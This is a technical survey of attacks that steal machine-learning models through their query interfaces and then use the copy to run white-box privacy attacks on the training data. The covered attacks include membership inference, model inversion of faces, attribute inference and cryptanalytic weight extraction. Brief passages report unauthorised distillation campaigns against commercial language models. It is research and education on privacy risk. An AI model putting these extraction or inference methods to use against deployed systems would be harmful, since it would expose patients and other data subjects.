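# Extending white-box privacy attacks to black-box settings through model stealing

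## Model access, training-data attacks and model stealing

A hospital trains a classifier on its patients' chest radiographs and lets outside users query it through an interface. A user uploads a radiograph and gets back a prediction, such as a 78% chance of pneumonia (an example from Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, 2026). The patients' records and the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, stay on the hospital's servers. But one user is an attacker who wants to know whose records the hospital trained on. The answer may be harmless if the training set covers the general population, but it reveals a diagnosis if the set holds only people with one disease. For example, Knolle and colleagues mention a model that predicts from routine blood tests how well a cancer immunotherapy will work. Anyone who can show that a person's record was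 used to train this model learns that the person has cancer.

Several attacks on training data need the model's parameters or work better with them. Knolle and colleagues regard such attacks as the larger threat but leave them out of their audit, because a careful hospital would not hand over its parameters. An attacker can get around this by stealing the model. They send many inputs to the hospital's model (the target model), train a local copy to give the same answers, and run the parameter-based attack on the copy, whose parameters they can read. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues suggested this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), calling extraction a possible "stepping stone" to attacks on training-data privacy. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, likewise list reconnaissance for later attacks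 as one of two motives for stealing a model, the other being theft.

The attacker trains the copy on the target model's answers rather than the patients' records, so it is unclear how much information about the patients the copy contains. A fair test therefore compares three results: the white-box attack on the target model, the same attack on the copy, and the best attack that queries the target model directly without copying it.

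### Levels of access

White-box access means that the attacker knows the model's architecture and its parameters, written $W$. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) describes what the attacker can compute with this knowledge. For any input $x$, the attacker can compute the output $f(x; W)$ and the activations, which are the intermediate values in each hidden layer. An attacker who also knows the correct label $y$ can compute the loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the label, and the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as either the parameters or the input's pixels vary. Some attacks need the gradient with respect to the parameters, and others need the gradient with respect to the input.

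With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's output. If the output is a full list of class probabilities, the attacker can still compute the loss, but not the activations or the gradients. The usual loss for a classifier is $-\log f(x)_y$, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. If the model assigns a 78% probability to pneumonia for a patient who has it, the loss is about 0.25; at 99%, it would be 0.01. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the predicted class. The attacker can then check whether the label is correct and, by making many queries with slightly altered inputs, find how large an alteration it takes to change the label.

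Researchers use the term "black-box" loosely, so two "black-box" results may have little in common. In *SoK*, a systematisation of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of predictions, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) found the term used both for services that return only a label and for services that return the gradient of the output with respect to the input. For a linear model, one such gradient reveals the whole weight vector.

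Nasr and colleagues compared black-box and white-box attacks on a publicly available network that classified 82% of test images correctly on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Their black-box attack correctly judged whether an image was in the training set 54.5% of the time and their white-box attack 74.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Most of the extra information came from the gradients with respect to the parameters. Training lowers the loss on the training records, which pushes the gradient on those records toward zero, and with millions of parameters this effect does not carry over evenly to records outside the training set. Activations helped much less, and simply extending the black-box attack to the hidden layers did not improve its accuracy. The 54.5% dates from 2018, and direct black-box attacks have become much better since, so the gap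 is probably narrower than these figures suggest.

### Four attacks on training data

In membership inference, the attacker has a record and tries to determine whether it was in the training set. The simplest version uses the model's loss on that record. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the attacker guesses "member" whenever the loss falls below a threshold. *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (2025) gives the example of an attacker in a small community who tests the partly known record of a neighbour, Alice, against a local hospital's model for predicting readmission. All the training records belong to diabetic patients, so a positive answer exposes Alice's diabetes.

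A low loss on a record is weak evidence that the model was trained on it, because some records are easy for any model. Attackers correct for this with shadow models, which they train themselves on similar data. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) introduced the technique and was the first to demonstrate membership inference on machine-learning models, including models trained on Google's and Amazon's cloud services. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) presents a version called LiRA, in which the attacker trains some shadow models with the record and some without it, fits a bell curve to the losses in each group, and checks under which curve the target model's loss is more likely. LiRA needs only black-box access, so an attack that works through a copy of the target model has to outperform attacks like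 it.

Membership in a training set does not always matter. *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) argues that when a training set samples only part of a population, people can plausibly deny what an attacker infers about them, and that the attacker cannot determine a sensitive attribute with certainty without uniqueness in the data. This objection is stronger for a model of the general population than for Alice's hospital, where being in the training set at all is sensitive. The same review counts membership in some datasets, such as one on addiction treatment, as a possible violation in itself.

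Model inversion starts without a record. Take a face recogniser with one class per person. The attacker picks a person's class $y$, starts from some arbitrary image $x$, and changes the pixels step by step so as to solve

$$\min_x \; L(f(x), y),$$

that is, to find the image that the model assigns to that person with the greatest confidence. The signal is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is why the original form of the attack requires white-box access, as Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of data reconstruction attacks. They also report a common criticism: the search yields a representative image for the class and not any particular training photograph. For a class that consists of one person's face, a representative image may be quite bad enough.

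In attribute inference, the attacker has most of a record and wants a missing entry. For example, an attacker may know a patient's age, sex and diagnosis but not whether the patient smokes. The attacker queries the model once with "smoker" filled in and once with "non-smoker", and keeps the value that gives the lower loss on the known diagnosis. Oksuz and colleagues class this as partial model inversion, and *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) lists it among attacks stronger than membership inference because it recovers content. With white-box access, the attacker can also search the activations, which sometimes encode attributes of an input that are unrelated to the model's task. Nasr and colleagues count information as leaked only if an attacker could not have learned it from a model trained on other data from the same distribution. If smoking is correlated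 with the diagnosis, the guess would work equally well for patients who were never in the training set, so by that definition the model has leaked nothing about this patient.

In property inference, the attacker tries to learn a property of the training set as a whole. Carlini and colleagues cite a classifier trained on logs from bitcoin-mining computers, which could reveal to an attacker whether the machines had been patched against the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre. The attacker usually trains shadow models on datasets with and without the property and learns to tell their weights apart. Some attacks fall between property inference and membership inference. In *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026), the attacker works out which public patient cohorts were used to train a clinical model. A cohort may be a small study, a rare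 cancer subtype or a single institution.

### How an attacker trains a copy

The basic loop is short. The attacker chooses inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, sends them to the target model $f$, and stores each answer next to its input, which produces a labelled dataset. The attacker then trains a new model $g$ on it in the ordinary way, by adjusting the parameters of $g$ to minimise

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k} f(x_i)_k \, \log g(x_i)_k ,$$

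where $k$ runs over the classes. This is the standard training loss with the target model's probabilities in the place of true labels. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, collect the many names that researchers have given to $g$, among them substitute, surrogate, knockoff, clone and student.

The attacker's choices are mostly about which inputs to send. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) sorts 47 papers on stealing image classifiers by the data the attacker has: data from the same distribution as the training set, data from the same domain (such as another hospital's public radiographs), unrelated images, or no real data, in which case the attacker generates artificial inputs. The attacker's effort is usually measured by the number of queries, which depends heavily on what the target model returns. Tramèr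 and colleagues needed up to 100 times more queries when the model returned only labels than when it returned confidence values. For some simple models, confidence values let the attacker solve for the weights exactly.

Model stealing of this kind is knowledge distillation without the owner's consent. Distillation is a standard method for making models smaller. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, train a small student model on the class probabilities of a large teacher. The relative probabilities of the wrong answers carry information about how the teacher generalises. For example, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but still many times more likely to be mistaken for that than for a carrot. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors after ordinary training and 74 after training that also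 matched the teacher's probabilities; the teacher made 67. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After a correction to one parameter, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. A student can thus learn something about a class from the teacher's answers to other inputs, at least on a task as easy as this one.

According to Oliynyk and colleagues, distillation can be used for model stealing only if the student learns from the teacher's outputs alone and the teacher's training is already finished. The companies that run large language models instead distinguish between authorised and unauthorised distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as routine when a laboratory applies it to its own models, and accuses three Chinese competitors of applying it to Claude through some 24,000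 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, calls the unauthorised kind "adversarial distillation". The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI make the same distinction in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). These campaigns targeted capabilities rather than training records, so they are evidence that outsiders can query commercial models and train on the outputs at great scale, but they provide little evidence about the risk to patients' privacy.

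Hospitals have also tried training one model on another's outputs, as in model stealing, to protect privacy. In *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records*, Kehl, Jee and colleagues (2024) trained a teacher model on confidential records at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and used it to label publicly available hospital documents. They then trained a student model on those labels so that they could share it with another cancer centre. They reasoned that the student would not expose the confidential records because it had no direct contact with them. An attacker who steals a model to study its training data makes the opposite assumption, that the copy can still reveal information about that data.

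### Measuring the copy and the attack

Two measures describe the copy. Task accuracy is the share of test inputs that the copy classifies correctly, and fidelity is the share on which the copy and the target model give the same label, right or wrong:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(g(x_i) = f(x_i)\big),$$

with $f$ and $g$ here standing for the predicted labels. The two can pull apart. If the target model is right on 90 of 100 test images and the copy on 95, they must disagree on at least five, so fidelity cannot exceed 95%. A thief who wants a useful product would take that copy gladly. For an attack on training data the target model's mistakes are worth keeping, and so are its exact probabilities: Jagielski and colleagues note that membership inference benefits when the copy closely reproduces the target's confidence. Fidelity as defined above ignores confidence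 altogether. A copy that answers 60% wherever the target model answers 99% can have perfect fidelity and still have lost the signal that membership inference reads.

The oldest measure of membership inference is attack accuracy, the share of correct guesses on an equal mix of members and non-members. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Kehl and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.71 for an attack on a deliberately overfit teacher and 0.55 for the attack on its student. The lower AUC is weaker evidence that distillation protects privacy than it seems, because that student had failed to learn from the teacher and gave nearly constant outputs.

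Accuracy and AUC are both averages, so they can hide the people who are most exposed. Suppose an attacker is given 1,000 patients from the training set and 1,000 from outside it. The attacker identifies 20 of the members with certainty and guesses at random for the other 1,980 people. That gives 20 + 990 = 1,010 correct guesses, an accuracy of 50.5%, and an AUC of 0.51. A second attacker with a 50.5% chance of being right about each person has the same accuracy but cannot identify a single member with confidence.

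Carlini and colleagues, whose argument this example follows, therefore recommend measuring the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which is the share of members the attacker identifies while mislabelling very few non-members as members, for example 0.1% of them. If the attacker may mislabel one of the 1,000 non-members, the first attacker finds about 21 members and the second about one. When Carlini and colleagues ran the simple loss attack on a real image classifier, its overall accuracy was 60%. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be most certain of membership, the guess was right only 48% of the time. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found no members.

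Even this measure pools everyone's records. Knolle and colleagues instead trained 200 models per dataset on random subsets of patients and computed a separate AUC for each record by comparing the confidence of models trained on it with that of models that were not. On seven medical datasets, the attacks were close to guessing when results were pooled but near-perfect against a small group of patients. The size of that group depended on the model. In a dermatology dataset, no record had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest network, but about one in ten did with a large one.

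## The first demonstration: recovering faces from a stolen classifier

Tramèr and colleagues suggested that a stolen model could be used to recover its training data, and they tested this on a small face recogniser. They knew what kind of model they were attacking, so they could treat each of its answers as an equation in the unknown parameters and solve for them.

### Solving for the parameters

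The easiest case is logistic regression, a standard classifier for yes-or-no questions. The model has one weight for each of its $d$ input features, collected in a vector $w$, and a constant $b$. It turns an input $x$ into a probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}} ,$$

and the attacker can undo this, because

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b .$$

The attacker chose $x$ and the service returned $p$, so each answer is one linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns. With $d+1$ queries, none of them redundant, the attacker can solve for the whole model. Take $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0.5$:

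| Input | Returned probability | $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | $b = 0.5$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | $w_1 + b = 2.5$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | $w_2 + b = -0.5$ |

The first row gives $b$, and subtracting it from the other two gives $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$.

On six datasets, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and at most 113, to copy a model. The copies gave the same label as the target models on every test input, with probabilities that differed by less than $10^{-9}$. The size of the training set doesn't affect the number of queries. A model with ten features takes 11 queries to steal, even if its owner trained it on a million patients' records.

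Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) report in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that linear models are still common in regulated fields such as banking, where rules favour decisions that people can explain. They show that an explanation can make stealing a model even easier. Some explanations give the smallest change to an input that would have reversed the decision. If "smallest" means straight-line distance, one such explanation reveals the decision boundary. In the example above, the model answers "yes" at (0, 0), and the nearest point on the boundary is (−0.2, 0.1). The line between the two points is perpendicular to the boundary, so its direction gives the ratio of the weights, 2 to −1. The direction does not give the size of the weights, because $w = (4, -2)$ and $b = 1$ have the same boundary but produce more confident answers. An attacker who needs the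 model's confidence, as in membership inference, also needs one returned probability.

For more than two classes, the analogous model is softmax regression. It gives each class $i$ its own weights $w_i$ and constant $b_i$, computes a score $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ for each class, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) explains that the logarithm of each probability differs from the class's score by an amount that is the same for every class but varies between inputs. Subtracting one class's log-probability from another's removes this amount and leaves a linear equation. Tramèr and colleagues instead fitted the copy to the returned probabilities by minimising the usual training loss. With a penalty on large weights, this loss has only one minimum for softmax regression, so the search cannot get stuck in a worse one. They copied a five-class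 model with 530 parameters perfectly using 530 queries, and reached 99.96% fidelity with half as many.

### Searching for a face

The other half of the attack came from Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. They trained classifiers on seven of the ten black-and-white photographs of each of the 40 people in the AT&T Faces dataset. For any image, a classifier returns 40 probabilities, one per person. To reconstruct the face of person $i$, the attacker starts the model inversion search from a blank image of 10,304 pixels and looks for the image $x$ with the highest probability $f_i(x)$. An attacker with the parameters can compute the entire gradient at once. On a softmax classifier, the search took an average of 5.6 steps and 1.4 seconds.

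Fredrikson and colleagues then showed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk each reconstruction next to five photographs and asked which of the five people it depicted, if any. For the softmax classifier, the workers answered correctly 75% of the time, and when the target was among the five, they picked the right person up to 87% of the time. Guessing would have been correct just under 20% of the time. The photographs of the target came from outside the training set, so the workers were recognising the person rather than a particular training image.

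Without the parameters, the attacker has to estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and measuring how the probability changes. This requires about two queries per pixel, or 20,608 per step. At 70 milliseconds per query, one step takes 24 minutes. The faces Fredrikson and colleagues obtained from the softmax classifier this way looked identical to those from the white-box attack.

### Copying the classifier first

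Fredrikson and colleagues left open how to make the black-box attack more efficient. Tramèr and colleagues proposed copying the classifier and running the search on the copy. They sent 41,216 queries to the softmax face classifier, which has 412,160 unknown parameters, one per pixel per person. They describe their system of 41,216 equations as under-determined, although each query returns 40 probabilities. The copy's probabilities differed from the target model's by roughly 0.001. White-box inversion of the copy produced faces that they could not tell apart by eye from those obtained with the target model.

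On this classifier, then, the white-box attack on the target model, the same attack on the copy and the direct black-box attack all seem to produce the same picture. The comparison is only visual, since Tramèr and colleagues did not repeat the test with workers. The copy's advantage is its cost:

| | Direct black-box attack | Attack through a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Queries for one face | about 20,600 | 41,216 |
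| Queries for all 40 faces | about 800,000 | 41,216 |
| Time for one face | 24 minutes | just under 11 hours |
| Time for all 40 faces | 16 hours | just under 11 hours |

Ten of the 11 hours went on solving for the parameters. Once the attacker has the copy, each further face is almost free. Reconstructing $k$ faces directly takes $20{,}600\,k$ queries, so the two attacks break even at

$$k = \frac{41{,}216}{20{,}600} \approx 2$$

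faces, and copying needs fewer queries from the third face on. Measured in time, the break-even point is about 27 faces. At the lowest price Google then charged for predictions, $0.50 per 1,000, all 40 faces would have cost about $21 through a copy and $400 directly. The attacker can also send all the queries for the copy in one batch, whereas in the direct attack each step depends on the answers to the one before.

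The figure of 20,600 queries per face is probably too low, because a single gradient step takes that many and the white-box search took 5.6 steps on average. If the direct search needs as many steps, recovering a face takes about 115,000 queries, and copying the classifier first takes fewer queries even for one face. But the number of parameters grows with the number of people the classifier recognises. If the number of queries needed to copy it grows in proportion, copying a recogniser of 1,000 people would take about a million. An attacker who wanted only one or two of those faces might need fewer queries to attack the target model directly.

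Copying might also help against a service that rounds its probabilities. Changing one pixel barely alters the probability, so rounding can erase the difference that the direct attack measures. When Fredrikson and colleagues rounded to the nearest 0.05, the direct attack no longer produced a recognisable face. Copying the model by solving for its parameters uses the probabilities themselves rather than tiny differences between them. On smaller softmax models, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places did not harm the copy, and that even two decimal places gave a much better copy than labels alone. They did not test rounding as coarse as 0.05 or try to reconstruct faces from a copy made with rounded answers, so it is only a guess that copying would get around this defence.

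### When the parameters are training records

For the face classifier, stealing the model and attacking its training data are two separate steps. For kernel logistic regression, a less common model, they are the same step. This model replaces the score $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ with

$$\sum_{r=1}^{s} \alpha_{i,r} \, K(x, x_r) + b_i ,$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_s$ are records from the training set, the $\alpha_{i,r}$ are weights, and the kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $K(x, x_r) = e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_r \rVert^2}$, which equals 1 when the inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The model classifies a new input by comparing it with stored training records, so those records are among its parameters. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009) had already pointed out that releasing a kernel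 classifier releases some people's private data. Tramèr and colleagues showed that the data can leak even if the owner releases only predictions.

The researchers built a model that stored 20 images of handwritten digits, each with 64 pixels. Of its 1,490 unknown parameters, 1,280 were pixels of training images. They assumed that the attacker knew how many images the model stored. Starting from random noise, they solved 50,000 equations for the parameters, and some of the recovered images closely resembled training digits. A second model stored all 1,257 of its training images, but this time they solved for only ten images. The results looked like an average training image for each digit.

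The evidence for the first model was five training digits shown beside the closest extracted images. Handwritten 3s look much alike, so a close match does not prove that the attack recovered a particular record. Cloud providers also did not offer kernel logistic regression at the time, so the case showed only a potential risk.

*Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues, 2025) provides much stronger evidence. Its attack targets kernel models trained on 500 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs that vary far more than digits do. The attacker knows the kernel but sees only the model's numerical outputs, and adjusts a set of candidate images and weights until they reproduce those outputs. Barzilai and colleagues counted a training image as recovered if it and one of the candidates were each other's closest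 match. The attack recovered 68% of the images from a regression model with an RBF kernel and 81% from one with a Laplace kernel. They also adapted an earlier attack, which uses the model's parameters, to an approximation of the RBF model, and it recovered 46%. With 700 candidates for the 500 images, the new attack recovered 97% from the Laplace model, all of them above a common threshold for high quality.

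Barzilai and colleagues also proved that more than $n(d+2)$ queries are enough to determine the training set exactly, where $n$ is the number of candidate images and $d$ the number of values per image. For 500 CIFAR-10 images, that is about 1.5 million queries. The guarantee holds only if the attacker finds a perfect fit, and the theorem does not cover how hard it is to find one. Recovery also depends on the type of model. On celebrity faces, they recovered 57% of the training images at high quality from a Laplace regression model, but under 2% from a support vector machine with the same kernel.

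### Why simple models favoured the attacker

The softmax face classifier has more in common with a kernel model than its formula suggests. The gradient that drives the search for person $i$'s face is

$$\nabla_x f_i(x) = f_i(x) \Big( w_i - \sum_j f_j(x) \, w_j \Big) .$$

Each step therefore adds a mixture of weight vectors to an image that started out blank. Those weight vectors may themselves be mixtures of training photographs because, as Barzilai and colleagues note for models of this form, many versions of gradient training that start from zero weights stay within the span of the training inputs. A mixture of seven photographs of the same face can look like that person even though the model does not store any individual photograph.

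Deeper networks were harder to invert, even with full access to their parameters. On a network with one hidden layer, Fredrikson and colleagues needed about 3,100 steps and 21 minutes per face, and recovered only a faint outline. A network with two hidden layers gave an even blurrier image. *The Secret Revealer* (2020) describes earlier attempts to invert neural networks as unconvincing, and uses a generative model to do better. Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that the direct black-box attack would take 50 to 80 days per face on their two deeper networks, so attacking a copy would have saved far more time on these networks than on the softmax classifier. But the network with one hidden layer has about 31 million parameters, and Tramèr and colleagues did not try to copy it.

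Hidden layers also make copying harder, because the loss can have many local minima and the search may end in the wrong one. Tramèr and colleagues needed 11,125 queries to reach 99.96% fidelity with a small network of 2,225 parameters, on the same dataset where 530 queries had been enough to copy the softmax model perfectly.

Knowing the type of model also helped. A general-purpose network of 111,005 parameters, trained to copy the same 530-parameter softmax model, reached a fidelity of 99.5% with ten times as many queries. Its probabilities were off by about 0.01, compared with less than $10^{-7}$ for a copy of the right type. An attacker who does not know the type can fit several types to the same queries and answers, and keep the one that best predicts answers held back for testing.

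The parameters of neural networks can encode training records too. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) describes conditions under which the trained parameters are a weighted sum of gradients at training points, so an attacker who has the parameters can search for records that would produce them. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) notes that an attacker who knows little about the data beforehand may not be able to identify the true records. These attacks start from the trained parameters. An attacker can get very close to those parameters for softmax regression by matching the model's answers, but two neural networks can give the same answers with different parameters.

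## Exact, functional and approximate copies

Two neural networks can give the same outputs with different weights, so "a copy of the model" can mean several things. An exact copy has the target model's own weights, apart from changes that cannot affect the output. A functionally equivalent copy returns the same output as the target for every possible input, whatever its weights. A high-fidelity copy matches the target's labels on most inputs, and a task-accurate copy only performs the task about as well as the target. Some attacks on the patients' records need an exact copy.

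Computers round their arithmetic, so researchers allow for small errors. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, call two models $f$ and $g$ $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent if

$$\Pr_x\big[\,|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta ,$$

that is, if their outputs differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on at most a share $\delta$ of inputs.

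### One function, many sets of weights

Most work on exact copying concerns networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. Here is a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + 4x_2 - 2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 3) .$$

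Multiply everything inside the first neuron by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The first term becomes $0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(20x_1 + 40x_2 - 20)$, and the function is the same as before, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(10z) = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. At the input (2, 1), for instance, both versions return 18. Swapping the two neurons changes nothing either. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, write the general rule for rescaling layer $k$ with a diagonal matrix $D$ of positive numbers:

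$$W^{(k)} \to D\,W^{(k)}, \qquad b^{(k)} \to D\,b^{(k)}, \qquad W^{(k+1)} \to W^{(k+1)} D^{-1} .$$

Every hidden neuron thus has a scale that no query can reveal.

Only some white-box attacks are sensitive to this scale. At the input (2, 1), the gradient with respect to the input is (6, 12) in both versions of the network, but the derivative with respect to the first neuron's first weight is 6 in the original and 0.6 in the rescaled version. An attack that uses parameter gradients can therefore get different values from a copy even if its outputs match the original's exactly.

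If the target returns only labels, its confidence also remains undetermined, as it does for a linear model. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying all the logits (the class scores before they are converted into probabilities) by the same positive number doesn't change any label.

### Reading weights from changes in slope

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the slope of its output is constant as long as no neuron switches on or off. The slope changes only at critical points, where some neuron's weighted sum passes through zero. Carlini and colleagues showed how to recover the weights from these changes. They compare the task to breaking a cipher with chosen messages, so researchers call this approach cryptanalytic extraction.

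In the example network, suppose the attacker holds $x_2$ at 0 and increases $x_1$. The output stays at 0 until $x_1 = 1$, then rises by 6 per unit until $x_1 = 3$, and by 4 per unit after that. The attacker has found two critical points. By querying a few inputs close to each one, the attacker can measure the gradient on both sides:

| Critical point | Gradient before | Gradient after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
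| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (6, 12) | (6, 12) |
| (3, 0) | (6, 12) | (4, 14) | (−2, 2) |

Each change equals one neuron's incoming weights times its outgoing weight. The first row shows that one neuron weights the inputs in the ratio 1 to 2. Its sum must be zero at (1, 0), so up to scale it computes $x_1 + 2x_2 - 1$. The second row gives $x_1 - x_2 - 3$ in the same way. The recovered network is

$$6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 3) ,$$

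which is the original with its first neuron rescaled.

The changes in slope do not show which side of a critical point a neuron is active on. For example, $6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 2x_2 + 1)$ would produce the same first row of changes. Two neurons have four possible combinations of signs, and only one of these gives a flat output below $x_1 = 1$ here. The number of combinations doubles with each additional neuron, and Carlini and colleagues had to search through them. Later attacks find the signs faster.

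For a deeper network, the attacker recovers the first layer, computes its outputs for any chosen input, treats these as the inputs to the second layer, and repeats the process. Errors in one layer carry over to the next. If the target returns only labels, the attacker cannot measure slopes directly but can trace the boundary between two classes. This boundary is flat except where it bends because a neuron switches, so the attacker can look for bends instead of changes in slope, although locating them takes far more queries.

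### How far exact extraction has come

Carlini and colleagues extracted networks of 210 to 100,480 parameters from their raw outputs, using about 65,000 to 3 million queries. The largest took under an hour to extract, but it had only one hidden layer. Depth was a greater obstacle than the number of parameters. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods could not efficiently get past the third hidden layer, and that a well-known extraction of a network with 1.2 million parameters had assumed the attacker knew the absolute values of the weights.

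Liu and colleagues extracted a network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, trained on CIFAR-10. They recovered 99.9% of the weights that can influence the output, but the copy was complete on only 73% of the input space, because the rest depends on at least one missing weight. The 99.9% figure overstates the attack's success, since about 98% of this network's weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. Some of the missing weights could not be recovered with any number of queries. To measure the weight between two neurons, the attacker needs an input at which the later neuron switches on or off while the earlier one is active. Sometimes no such input exists, even though both neurons are active together elsewhere. With 16 neurons per layer, the attack failed at the seventh layer.

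*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack that recovers a network's function, up to a constant factor, from labels alone. The number of queries it needs roughly doubles with each neuron. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that a single neuron that is almost always active can block later methods meant to avoid this growth, and that finding inputs at which such a neuron switches off becomes exponentially harder with depth. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) reported the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks. These networks classified handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing.

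| Work | Target returns | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Quality of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | raw output | 1 of 128 neurons | 100,480 | 3 million | output error below $10^{-7}$ |
| Liu and colleagues | raw output | 8 of 8 neurons | about 25,000 | about 930 million | complete on 73% of the input space |
| Ito and colleagues | label only | 4 of 16 neurons | about 13,500 | 5 billion | same label on 98.5% (digits) and 100% (clothing) of inputs |
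| Ito and colleagues | label only | 6 of 16 neurons | about 14,000 | 106 billion | same label on 99.9% (digits) and 99.7% (clothing) of inputs |

The first of these extractions would have cost about $1,500 and the last about $53 million at Google's 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000 predictions. Ito and colleagues measured the agreement rates in the last two rows on random noise, so the rates are weak evidence of agreement on real images.

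Other work from the autumn of 2026 extends the method to new targets. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) recovers both the architecture and the weights of convolutional networks, the usual type for images. Earlier attacks assumed that the attacker knew the architecture. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) defeats a training method that makes neurons resemble one another to prevent extraction. On six protected digit classifiers, it raises the share of first-layer neurons recovered, up to scale and sign, from 0% to 100%. For Transformers, the networks behind language models, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) attacks feed-forward blocks in isolation, whereas a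 customer can query only the whole model.

These attacks are still far from working on deployed networks. ResNet-50, a common choice for medical images, has about 25 million parameters, roughly 250 times as many as the largest network in the table. Most of the attacks also assume that the attacker may send any numbers as input, even ones that do not form a valid image, and that the target computes with 64-bit precision. Many deployed models use 32 or 16 bits, and the coarser rounding makes it harder to measure accurately the slopes that the attacker has to compare. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a study of weight extraction through power measurements, rules out cryptanalytic extraction for its own targets because they are larger convolutional networks that compute with 16 bits. Abad and colleagues get better estimates at lower precision, especially 32 bits, by combining all of the target's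 outputs instead of using one.

Biswas and colleagues gave their attack access to the target's gradients, hidden activations and, for some steps, its true weights. Even with this access, the networks reconstructed from two CIFAR-10 classifiers agreed with their targets on only 56% and 58% of inputs.

### Approximate copies are not unique

An attacker who faces a network of realistic size has to train a copy on the query record instead. The record contains the target's answers only for the inputs the attacker sent, and many different networks fit them about equally well. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, measured how much such networks differ. Their targets were small networks trained on US census data, ResNet-50 classifiers for medical images, and a language model that classifies the sentiment of financial news.

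They stole each target in two ways. One used Knockoff Nets, which chooses its queries adaptively, and the other trained a copy on the probabilities the target returned for an auxiliary dataset. They then created variants of each copy by dropout, which disables randomly chosen parts of a network. They used ten dropout rates from 1% to 10% and drew 5,000 variants at each rate, or 500 for the language model. Besides fidelity, they report two measures of how much the variants disagree with the copy. Discrepancy is the largest share of test inputs on which any single variant disagrees, and ambiguity is the share on which at least one variant disagrees.

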